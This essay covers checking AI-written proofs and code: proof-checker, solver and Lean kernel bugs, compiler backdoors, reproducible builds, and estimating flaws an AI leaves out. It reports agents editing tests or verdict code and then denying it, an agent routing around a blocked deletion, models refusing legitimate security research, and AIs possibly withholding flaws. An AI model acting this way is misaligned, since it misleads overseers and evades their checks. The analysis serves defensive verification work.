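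Other critics share these doubts. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the biological proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though he supports using AI to write verified software. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

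Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answers that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it covers everything that could really happen. Suppose a room must stay below 50 degrees, and the model's only assumptions are that the heater raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute and that the room does not warm up when the heater is off. A controller checks the temperature every minute and switches the heater off at 48 degrees or above, so the temperature stops rising. If the reading is below 48, the room cannot reach 50 before the next check. So a room that starts below 50 stays below 50, and the proof needs no data about the walls or the movement of the air.

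This answers Dickson's objection about measurement in cases where a simple limit is enough. It also shows that a guarantee can allow some risk, since someone could prove that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. But the proof cannot establish that the heater never exceeds 2 degrees a minute, or that nobody will bring in a second heater. In case such assumptions fail, Ammann suggests a monitor that compares measurements with the model and switches control to a simpler, safer system when they disagree. This works if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and the safer system can still recover, which may not be true of a drone about to hit someone.

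The reply also offers a simpler test for viruses than simulating a body. Scientists would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it needs far less computation. It would still require a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous combination. According to the post itself, the wider system of biological defences that Ammann builds on this test is too hard for current methods.

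Omohundro responds differently in a comment under Ammann's post. He says that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would have to refuse all others, and that nobody was proposing to predict automatically which DNA is harmful. A list avoids the need to simulate a body, and proving that software correctly compares a sequence with a list is clearly feasible. But this is a narrower claim than the 2023 paper's, which described AI that would make only designs "provably safe for humans". Here, the board decides what is safe, and the proof establishes only that the machine follows the board's decision.

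Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. In another comment under the post, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted objects that nobody has demonstrated a model that is both safe to rely on and precise enough to be useful. The critic also thinks a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model still holds. The lack of a demonstration is a more serious problem, and the reply offers arguments and proposals but no working system.

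Even a perfect model may not describe the user's actual machine. Dickson points out that a real device may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor that the proof's description omits. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular device, but agrees that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

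## Checking the proof checker, the compiler and the build

A good specification is of little use if the program that checks the proof against it makes mistakes. Someone wrote that program, a compiler turned it into machine instructions, and someone distributed the result. A fault at any of these steps can make a bad proof look valid, and AI models are now good enough at finding faults that a hostile one could look for them on purpose. Defenders can't remove this risk, but they can reduce it by making the part they have to trust much smaller and by designing the system so that several separate parts would have to fail together for a bad proof to pass.

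### A refutation that needs no search

A solver that reports "no solution exists" has to supply a proof, and LRAT is a common format for such proofs. The problem consists of clauses, each of which lists alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Here are four clauses about two statements, *x* and *y*:

| Number | Clause | Combination it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* or *y* | Both false |
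| 2 | *x* or not *y* | *x* false, *y* true |
| 3 | not *x* or *y* | *x* true, *y* false |
| 4 | not *x* or not *y* | Both true |

The right-hand column covers every combination, so there is no solution. An LRAT proof avoids such a list by adding new clauses that follow from earlier ones, until it reaches a clause that nothing can satisfy. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives the proof for this example:

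- Step 5 adds the clause "*x*", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then requires *y* to be true, which leaves clause 2 with no true alternative. So *x* must be true.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no alternatives and can never be true, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *y* true, and clause 4 has no true alternative left. This time the checker assumed nothing, so the original clauses contradict each other.

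If 1 stands for *x* and 2 for *y*, the whole certificate is two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line contains the step's number, the new clause, a zero, the hint and another zero.

A solver may explore millions of dead ends before it finds a proof, but the checker never searches. It looks up the clauses in the order the hint lists them, confirms that all but one of the alternatives in each are already false, and marks the remaining one true. In the last clause, it confirms that every alternative is false. A wrong hint makes the step fail. An older format, DRAT, has no hints, so its checkers must find the relevant clauses themselves and need more code. LRAT also allows a more complicated kind of step that this example doesn't need, but the Isabelle specification of the whole check is only 26 lines long. Real certificates can be several gigabytes, and the checker treats every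 line the same way.

### Two verified checkers for each format

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, published in November 2026, Philipp had AI agents build checkers for LRAT and for several richer kinds of certificate. In his threat model, an agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial, tell the verifier to assume what it should prove, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or report a success that never happened. The design has to work against an adversary that gains from every passing verdict, although he does not assume that the agents are plotting against anyone in particular. The system should not certify a false claim even if solvers give wrong answers, certificates are forged, or the software that turns a program into questions for a solver mistranslates it. If the system declines to certify a claim, the claim may still be either true or false.

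The agents wrote two checkers for most formats. They proved one sound in Isabelle, which then generated its code. They wrote the other in Rust for speed and verified it with Verus. The two rely on different proof tools and compilers, so a bug in one compiler should affect only one checker. They are not fully independent, because the agents that wrote the Rust version had read the Isabelle version. Certificates about the fixed-size numbers that processors use have only one checker, in Isabelle.

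Using Verus to verify the fast checkers created a circular dependency. Verus accepts a program when the solver z3 reports that no counterexample exists, so the fast checkers would have depended on the kind of solver they were supposed to check. Philipp's agents modified z3 to write a certificate with every such report, then verified 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers. Verus sent 3,726 queries to z3. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and the separate Isabelle checker accepted the other 16. This removed the circular dependency because a checker that does not rely on Verus or z3 accepted every certificate. Another tool recomputed each query and confirmed that Verus had sent z3 the right one, although it covered only the last stage of Verus's translation. All this checking took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the verification itself.

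The perfect score shows that the certificate format covers the code it was built for, but not how well it would work on other people's code. Apart from the three checkers, the packages were small examples. Nine came from an earlier tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before it designed the format. The earlier stages of Verus's translation also remain trusted, and Philipp knows of three bugs there, each of which lets an ordinary program "prove" something false.

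### Faults in existing solvers and checkers

Philipp also tested tools that other people rely on, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports faults in three proof checkers and five solvers. The checkers are small programs that do a simple job, but each of them certified something false. The first, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hint as a refutation of "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *y*", which are both true whenever *y* is. The second, lrat-trim, treated the clause "*x* or not *x*" as if it established *x*. The third, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it read −010 as −8 and found a contradiction that was not there.

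Solvers have equally basic faults. The solver z3 reported that no set of numbers from 0 to 3 includes 0 and has four members when combined with itself, but {0, 1, 2, 3} does. The solvers clasp, Boolector and Bitwuzla also reported "no solution" for problems that have one. If a defender used a solver to check whether any attack path exists, the same kind of error could hide an attack.

The solver Sundance had a different fault. Its input added the constraint that *x* is 1, withdrew it, and then added the constraint that *x* is 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a proof that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because the clauses it received do contradict each other, but they were not the clauses of the original problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

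Philipp reported most of the faults on 18 November. Within three days, the maintainers of clasp had fixed both of its faults, and the maintainers of z3 had closed three reports, two of them with a fix.

### Attacks on the rules around the checkers

Philipp then tested whether a false claim could get through the whole system. He first asked AI agents to attack it, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so he used a fixed list of planted faults. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the verified checkers rejected all five forged LRAT proofs, and the tool that checks Verus's translation stopped all 39 attacks on it.

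The rules around the checkers had six gaps. In three, a safeguard existed but caught only some forms of what it was supposed to stop. The other three had no safeguard. For example, nothing rejected tests that checked nothing, and nothing enforced the translation check, which ran only because the agents had instructions to run it. The most serious gap allowed a checker to display "verified" after correctly rejecting a proof. The checkers had soundness proofs, but the safeguards were ordinary code written by the same agents and had less adversarial testing.

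Philipp closed all six leaks, and every attack on the list then failed. This shows that the repairs stop those attacks, but it doesn't show that they would stop new ones.

Two unplanned incidents were at least as informative. Before the safety training halted the first design, one attacking agent altered the code that displays the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. This is a good reason to inspect the files and ignore what an agent reports about its own work. Later, the agent coordinating the project tried to delete leftover files. When a safeguard blocked the deletion, the agent tried a command that the safeguard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. That agent seems to have been doing legitimate work, so a safeguard can fail even without a hostile agent.

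The agents are models of one family (mostly Claude Opus 5.5) and may share blind spots. These matter less for the proofs, which different kernels and solvers check, than for the specifications, the reviews and the parsers that read input files. No person reviewed the parsers, and one of them has no second version to compare it with. When Philipp's team of agents planted 18 faults in that parser, their original tests missed 15, including three that could have led the system to accept false claims. New tests now catch all 18. None of this testing would catch a backdoor that the specification permits.

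### A false proof that two Lean kernels accepted

Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal depend on Lean's kernel, which checks only the finished proof. But a Lean file is also a program, and building it runs the author's code in the same process as the kernel, where hostile code can interfere with the check. For proofs from people or systems that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It exports the finished proof as plain data, checks the data separately, and confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for.

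On 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) announced a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile author could use it to prove anything, but only with code running alongside the kernel, so comparator was safe. Six days later Lean announced another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even against comparator.

Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on skybrian's weblog, quotes an account of the case by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. When someone defines one type of data inside another, the kernel builds a helper type and checks that. If none of the definition's fields used a parameter, the helper type left it out, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression in that parameter, derive a contradiction,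 and use it to "prove" that the faulty 64-byte bounds check never reads outside its memory.

Lean's usual front end would have caught the expression, but an author could bypass it by sending the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short example and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

Running a second kernel did not necessarily help. nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did examine the unused parameter. But Kumar's proof put an expression there that an older version of nanoda accepted because of an unrelated bug. The newest version rejected it, thanks to a fix made only a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because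 its developers had copied that part of the design.

Each extra kernel that checks a proof makes an attack harder, provided it was written independently and users keep it up to date. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a good reason to expect several kernels to catch accidental errors, but a hostile author can look for a different bug in each one, as in Kumar's proof.

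The Lean Kernel Arena, a website where developers compare proof checkers, runs more than 30 of them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. One of its test pages, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, describes a later bug of this kind, which was still in the official kernel in early August. The kernel could treat two different expressions as equal if their short internal hashes happened to match, and exporting the proof did not prevent this. Most kernels that derived the relevant rule themselves rejected the proof. In late November the official kernel passed all the arena's scored tests, but one experimental checker still accepted the proof in the test for Kumar's bug.

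Faults outside the kernel can mislead users too. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked, because of a flaw in a low-level function that cuts up text. Some projects also choose to rely on more than the kernel. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, parts of Microsoft's SymCrypt proofs run as compiled code, so anyone who accepts them also has to trust Lean's compiler. Switching to another proof assistant would not remove the problem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others.

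### Checking 17 million lines about prime numbers

The largest public test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Nobody could read it in a day, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

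One day later, the organisation that develops Lean (the Lean Focused Research Organization) and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Mint (2026) quotes their joint statement, which declares that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They had to establish several things:

- **The library proves the right theorem.** Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge or Claude for the wording. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two separate tools matched the library's five main theorems to the intended statements.
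- **The proof adds no assumptions of its own.** Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the axioms behind the theorems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*.
- **Everyone checked the same proof.** Dozens of people built the library independently and got an identical proof file, as TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports.
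- **Every step is valid.** Several kernels accepted the proof, including Lean's official one and others in different programming languages. nanoda alone checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems.

The kernels checked an exported file of plain data and never ran Alpöge's code. People had to run that code to build the library and create the export, which is a reason to build on an isolated machine. But hostile code at that stage could only change the contents of the file, and a false theorem would be accepted only if the altered file passed every kernel and matched the right statement.

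Getting a false proof past every kernel is harder than it was in July. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. A mistake like the forgotten parameter should make such a soundness proof fail. But another checker has to check the soundness proof, and a compiler has to translate the kernel faithfully. The soundness proof also has to assume that Lean's logic is free of contradictions, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians would worry about that assumption. A false proof would now need either a fault in the logic or separate faults in several kernels, at least two of which have soundness proofs.

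The checks were not quite complete when the certification came out. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of them, and iXBT reports that on 22 November the official kernel was still rechecking the full export. That kernel had already checked each module when the library was built, which is probably what the joint statement refers to. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved.

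### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Everything so far assumes that the program that runs is the one its authors wrote. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can break that assumption without leaving any trace in the source code. His attack has three steps:

1. He changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that he knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
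2. He adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and restores the original clean source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. A suspicious user who recompiles the compiler from its clean source has to use the installed binary, which puts both changes back. The same method would work on a proof checker. Even if its source were proved correct, the compiled program could still accept any certificate that contained a secret number.

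Thompson concluded that people can trust only code they have created entirely themselves, and that no amount of reading source code helps. A proof about a binary, like those Anthropic and DeepMind produced, does help, but users also need a trustworthy binary of the proof checker.

### Compiling the compiler with a second compiler

Diverse double-compiling is David A. Wheeler's method for detecting Thompson's attack. He presented it in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The defender has the suspect compiler's binary, A, and its published source, S. In the simplest case, compiling S with A produces an exact copy of A. The defender also needs a second compiler, T, preferably unrelated to the first.

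```
stage1 = T compiles S
stage2 = stage1 compiles S
compare stage2 with A, byte by byte
```

The stage 1 file will differ from A because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions, so comparing the files at this point would reveal nothing. But stage 1 should behave as S describes, since T compiled it from S.

Suppose A matches its source code, S. Then A and stage 1 both behave as S describes, so they produce the same file when they compile S. Compiling S with A produces A, so stage 2 must be identical to A.

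Suppose A contains Thompson's attack. A then has instructions that nothing in S describes. Stage 2 was built using only T and S, neither of which contains the attack, so it lacks those instructions and the two files differ. So if the files match, A corresponds to its source.

The argument assumes that T translates S correctly and does not contain the same attack. T can be slow, have other bugs or even contain its own backdoor, as long as none of this affects how it compiles S. The argument also assumes that the compiler gives the same output every time it compiles the same source, and that the computer running the test does not falsify the comparison. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt T in advance in a coordinated way, but the defender can choose T at the last minute, perhaps from an old disc.

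A mismatch can come from an ordinary bug rather than an attack. When Wheeler tested the Tiny C Compiler, one difference came from leftover junk bytes in stored numbers. He later got an exact match for GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with Intel's compiler as T. The method also detected a deliberate attack in a Lisp compiler.

A match does not show that S is harmless. If the compiler's source contains a backdoor, both routes will reproduce it, so someone still has to read S or prove something about it.

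### Rebuilding software to compare the result

Most people download software as a binary and trust that it came from the published source. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Many builds are not, because the resulting file records the build time or a folder name, or depends on the order in which the computer listed the input files. Developers fix this by setting a constant build time and sorting the input files.

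Independent people can then rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the published version. If the hashes match, the published binary is what that source and those tools produce, so an attacker who controls only the developer's build machine can no longer add anything unnoticed. The people who built the Riemann library did the equivalent for a proof. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a separate agent rebuilds each program from a clean state and compares the result, bit for bit, with the version from the agent that wrote the program.

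This protection works only if somebody rebuilds the program, and it assumes that the build tools haven't been tampered with. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted file. The choice of source also matters. Rebuilding from xz's release package, for example, would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, because the package contained the script that activated it.

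| Where the attacker hides the backdoor | Rebuild and compare | Diverse double-compiling of the compiler | Proof about the finished binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program's public source | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if it breaks the specification |
| In the release package but not the public source | Catches it only in a rebuild from the public source | Misses it | Catches it if it breaks the specification |
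| On the developer's build machine | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if it breaks the specification |
| In the compiler that everyone uses | Misses it | Catches it, unless the second compiler contains the same attack | Catches it if it breaks the specification |

Another option is to avoid relying on a large existing compiler binary. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, showed how to build their compilers in stages, starting from a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand. They still needed a working Linux kernel and a ready-made interpreter to run the stages.

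For a program as simple as an LRAT checker, people can combine these methods with reasonable effort. One existing checker, cake_lpr, has been proved correct down to its machine code. In Philipp's tests it was about eight times slower than his fast checker, which relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. A defender could use the fast checker for everyday work and run cake_lpr on the few results that matter most, though both would still depend on the processor running their instructions correctly.

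## Estimating what the AI left out

Even a verified checker on a trustworthy machine can examine only what the AI submits. An omission is a flaw the AI didn't report or a fix it didn't supply, whether because it couldn't or because it chose not to.

A better checker won't help when an AI leaves out a flaw, because the checker can only test what the AI reports. An author whose patch is wrongly rejected can rewrite it or appeal to a person, but neither remedy works for a flaw that was never reported. For example, the 94% confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard shows that few of the reviewed reports were false, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

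### Why no checker is perfect

Even a well-made checker can reject good work. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved something similar for every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The same argument applies to memory errors.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever writes outside its own memory. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, anyone could write this program, Q:

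```
simulate P on x, without writing outside Q's memory
write one byte outside Q's memory
```

If P never stops, Q never reaches its second line, so it is safe. If P stops, Q breaks the rule. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

Every automatic checker that takes arbitrary programs must accept some bad ones, reject some good ones, or sometimes fail to answer. Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle avoid this by trying every possible state, but even a small program has far too many states to try.

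Defenders usually give up completeness first, since an honest author can usually rewrite a good program that the checker rejects. For example, a simple checker might track the range of each number but not how the numbers are related. In the corrected 64-byte bounds check, it calculates that *offset* is at most 64 and *i* is at most 63, so it rejects the function because *offset* + *i* could be 127. The sum never actually exceeds 63, because a large *length* forces a small *offset*. The programmer can satisfy the checker by testing *offset* + *i* again before each read, which makes the program only slightly slower.

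Tools that search for flaws face a similar trade-off, and theirs does lead to omissions. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, by Le, Raad and colleagues, builds on a logic for proving that a bug is present. A tool that reports only what it can prove raises no false alarms, but bugs may remain when it reports nothing. Other tools report anything suspicious, and people have to read the reports. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a tool called Creed that could find 39 vulnerabilities in a test set, but a person might have to read 310 reports to identify them all. With VulTrial, a rival tool in which several AI agents debate and filter the findings, a person might read only about 70 reports but would find just 21 vulnerabilities. Finding the other 18 with Creed means reading about 13 more reports for each, so a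 maintainer who is tired of false alarms may well prefer the tool that misses more.

### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many frogs in a second catch have marks. Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, describes how the same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of bugs in a program.

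Suppose one AI finds 40 flaws and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 flaws on both lists. The second AI found half of the first AI's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are half of the total:

```
total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60
```

Together the two AIs found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 50 to about 70.

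The method assumes the searches are independent, so shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the program really has 100 flaws, and neither AI can find 40 of them. The lists and the estimate would be the same, but 50 flaws would remain unfound instead of 10. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, because both AIs tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap.

AI models share blind spots. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real code changes that had introduced or failed to remove a vulnerability, from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change without a hint. Their recall, the share of the flaws they found, ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. The four best models each missed about a quarter of the flaws, and none of the others missed more than 67.5%.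 All eight models missed 23 of the flaws. If their misses were independent, all eight would miss the same flaw at most about once in a thousand cases, so together they would probably have found every flaw.

The estimate can also be too high if reviewers do not notice that two reports describe the same flaw, because the overlap then looks too small. In the example, recognising only 10 of the 20 matches doubles the estimate to 120. Such matches are easy to miss. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped 48 crashes from ten known bugs by their chains of function calls and got 20 groups instead of ten. The estimate also rises if the AIs divide the work, with one examining file handling and the other the network code, because they have few chances to find the same flaw.

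Running one model twice is a cheaper way to estimate what it left out. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws the same model found in two runs combined. A second run therefore recovers flaws the model missed by chance, but both runs have the same weaknesses.

It is also risky to assume that a search is complete because new findings have stopped. Kim and colleagues had seven models look for unknown flaws in twelve components of the Windows kernel, without the source code. GPT-6 Sol found 43 new bugs in the last third of its budget, nearly twice as many as in the middle third. In the last third of their budgets, Grok 4.7 found one new bug and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two, so their results alone could have suggested that few bugs were left.

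### Hiding known flaws

A maintainer can measure recall more directly by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many the AI reports. Suppose the AI finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, or 75%, along with 45 flaws that nobody knew about. If it also found 75% of the unknown flaws, there were 60 of them, and about 15 remain.

This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. The flaws DARPA's organisers planted in curl were probably too easy to find. The number of flaws per file also matters. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of flaws in C files with one flaw each but only 39% in files with nine. Newer models may do better, but a test with one flaw per file could still overestimate recall on files with many flaws.

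The list of known flaws can also be biased. Snyk, a security company, compared AI agents with its own conventional analysis tool in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). The reference list came from that tool, so the tool scored 100% by definition, and a real flaw that only an AI found did not count as a match. The benchmark still shows that the two approaches miss different flaws, which is a reason to use both.

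### Twenty-one known logic bugs

Logic bugs are a hard test of recall because general testing tools rarely detect them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026), the study of 21 such bugs mentioned earlier, compared four ways of using AI to find them and concluded that the simplest worked best.

Help Net Security reports that the 21 bugs came from the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Mythos 5 did not see the fixes. To get credit for a bug, the model had to submit an input that produced different results in the old and fixed versions. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. The researchers then repeated the test and gave the model the rule that each bug violated.

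| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 2 |

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to find values that lead to a particular result. In this trial, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code when given the rule, but the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two.

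In code review and informal proofs, the model's main difficulty was working out which rule to check. Researchers had this problem long before language models. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues observed that the rules a system must follow are often undocumented, and inferred them from contradictions in the code. For example, code that uses a pointer and then checks whether it is empty is contradictory, because the programmer must have assumed it was not empty when using it. A maintainer who writes down the rules could improve an AI's recall considerably, though probably by less than in Anthropic's test, which supplied only the relevant rule.

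Models may find some bugs because they remember them from training. Using code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic also asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. So the newer models are better at finding bugs, but memory may have raised their overall scores. Mythos 5.2 found 10 of the other 12 bugs (83%), compared with 56% of the unrecognised ones, though the samples are small and the unrecognised bugs may be harder.

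The models also found 316 bugs that were not among the 21. The projects had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. An AI judge verified these findings, so some may be wrong. Even so, a model can miss several of the bugs in a test while finding many that the testers did not know about.

### Rival models and bounties

A search by a rival developer's model gives direct evidence of omissions, because the original AI left out every confirmed flaw that only the rival model finds. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, reports in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) that each model finds a different share of the bugs in the same code.

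Models can differ greatly even on a single flaw. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company Vidoc tested two models on a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Anthropic had publicised. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. In another company's test, the smaller model Qwen3 32B described the same code as "robust to such scenarios". A confident all-clear from one model is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, but checking with a rival model adds less when both tend to miss the same flaws.

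A project can also pay people to find what the AI missed. Each valid report proves that the AI missed something, but a lack of reports means little unless skilled people have looked. Someone who finds a serious flaw may also be able to sell it to attackers for more than the bounty. The project needs to require a crashing input or an equally mechanical test, or it may receive the kind of made-up reports that led curl to stop paying.

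Some evidence suggests that bug bounties miss a great deal. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The post argues that many companies with similar numbers already had bounty programmes and audits, but it gives no source for this. Anthropic's total also probably includes many minor issues.

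### Asking for a proof instead of a list

A defender can avoid estimating omissions by asking the AI to prove that a certain kind of flaw is absent. An AI can leave a flaw off a list of findings without anyone noticing, but it can't validly prove that a program never writes outside its memory if the program can do so. It has to fix the flaw or fail to deliver the proof, and the defender can see that the proof is missing. The defender can then treat unproved code as unsafe, whatever the reason for the failure.

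Attempting a proof can also reveal flaws that AI review misses. Monad orders transactions before executing them, using account balances that are a few blocks old. It reserves 10 units of its currency in each account so that the sender can still pay the fee for an accepted transaction. In an early design, the check at the end of a transaction covered only the sender's account. Bob's transaction could therefore run code that emptied Alice's account after Monad had accepted her next transaction, leaving her unable to pay its fee. Such a failure could halt the whole blockchain.

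Category Labs found this mistake in July 2025 while proving by hand, in Rocq, that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. In June 2026 its researchers gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed the mistake but found a different and perhaps subtler one.

Another bug, in the C++ code that implemented the check, had crashed one computer on Monad's test network. Opus 4.8 failed to find it in repeated trials. The researchers then gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch. The model produced a false proof, but when they asked for a counterexample to the specification, it found the bug. An informal proof from an AI therefore can't replace a machine-checked one. Writing the specification may still be worthwhile even if the proof is never completed, because Category Labs reports that AI agents can spend days trying to prove something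 false but often find a counterexample quickly when asked for one.

Category Labs chose these few cases from its own work, and models are improving. Opus 4.6 missed another design bug in ordinary review and found it only when it attempted a proof, while Opus 4.8 found the same bug without attempting one. Category Labs notes that Opus 4.8's training data might have included discussion of the bug.

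Flaws outside the specification or the proved code can still go unreported, and Category Labs has not yet verified the part of Monad that decides which transactions to accept.

### Inability and deliberate withholding

AI models often inspect a function and fail to report a serious flaw that someone later finds there, even when they are presumably trying to find everything. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown Windows flaw, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a flaw in it. An AI that withheld the flaw on purpose would produce the same report, so the report alone can't show whether the AI missed the flaw or withheld it.

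An AI may also leave out a flaw it could find, for reasons other than hostility. Its instructions may make it too cautious. When Yang and colleagues ran models through OpenAI's Codex Security tool, recall fell by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the models declined to report anything. The model may also refuse the work. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview objected to some legitimate security research. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* reports that the provider's misuse filters can block people looking for bugs in their own software.

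An AI sometimes leaves out a problem it could find because nobody has asked the right question. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes a test in which five models wrote code and reviewed it for ten common causes of failure in live systems. They caught the problem in 13% of reviews, but caught it every time when asked what could break. At Category Labs, GPT-5.2 produced a sound design and correctly judged it stricter than the company's. The model didn't mention that the company's design had a bug, but found it on the first attempt when the researchers asked for a counterexample. A defender should therefore try more specific questions before concluding that the AI is incapable or dishonest.

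Records of what the AI did can narrow the gap further. In the Windows tests, a program outside the agents' reach logged every crash, whether or not the agent reported it. A defender can check such a log for crashes missing from the AI's reports. Some will be duplicates, but a distinct and serious crash that the AI saw and never mentioned needs an explanation. This method cannot catch an AI that leaves out a flaw it noticed while reading the code but never triggered.

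Testers can hide known flaws to look for signs that an AI is withholding some of what it finds. If it reports 80% of the minor flaws but only 30% of the severe ones, the severe ones may simply be harder to find. That explanation becomes much less likely if rival models report both kinds equally often. The hidden flaws have to look natural, because an AI that recognises a test could report everything in it. Rare withholding would still be hard to detect. An AI that withholds one flaw in a hundred would report all of 20 hidden flaws 82% of the time, and a single miss would look like an ordinary mistake.

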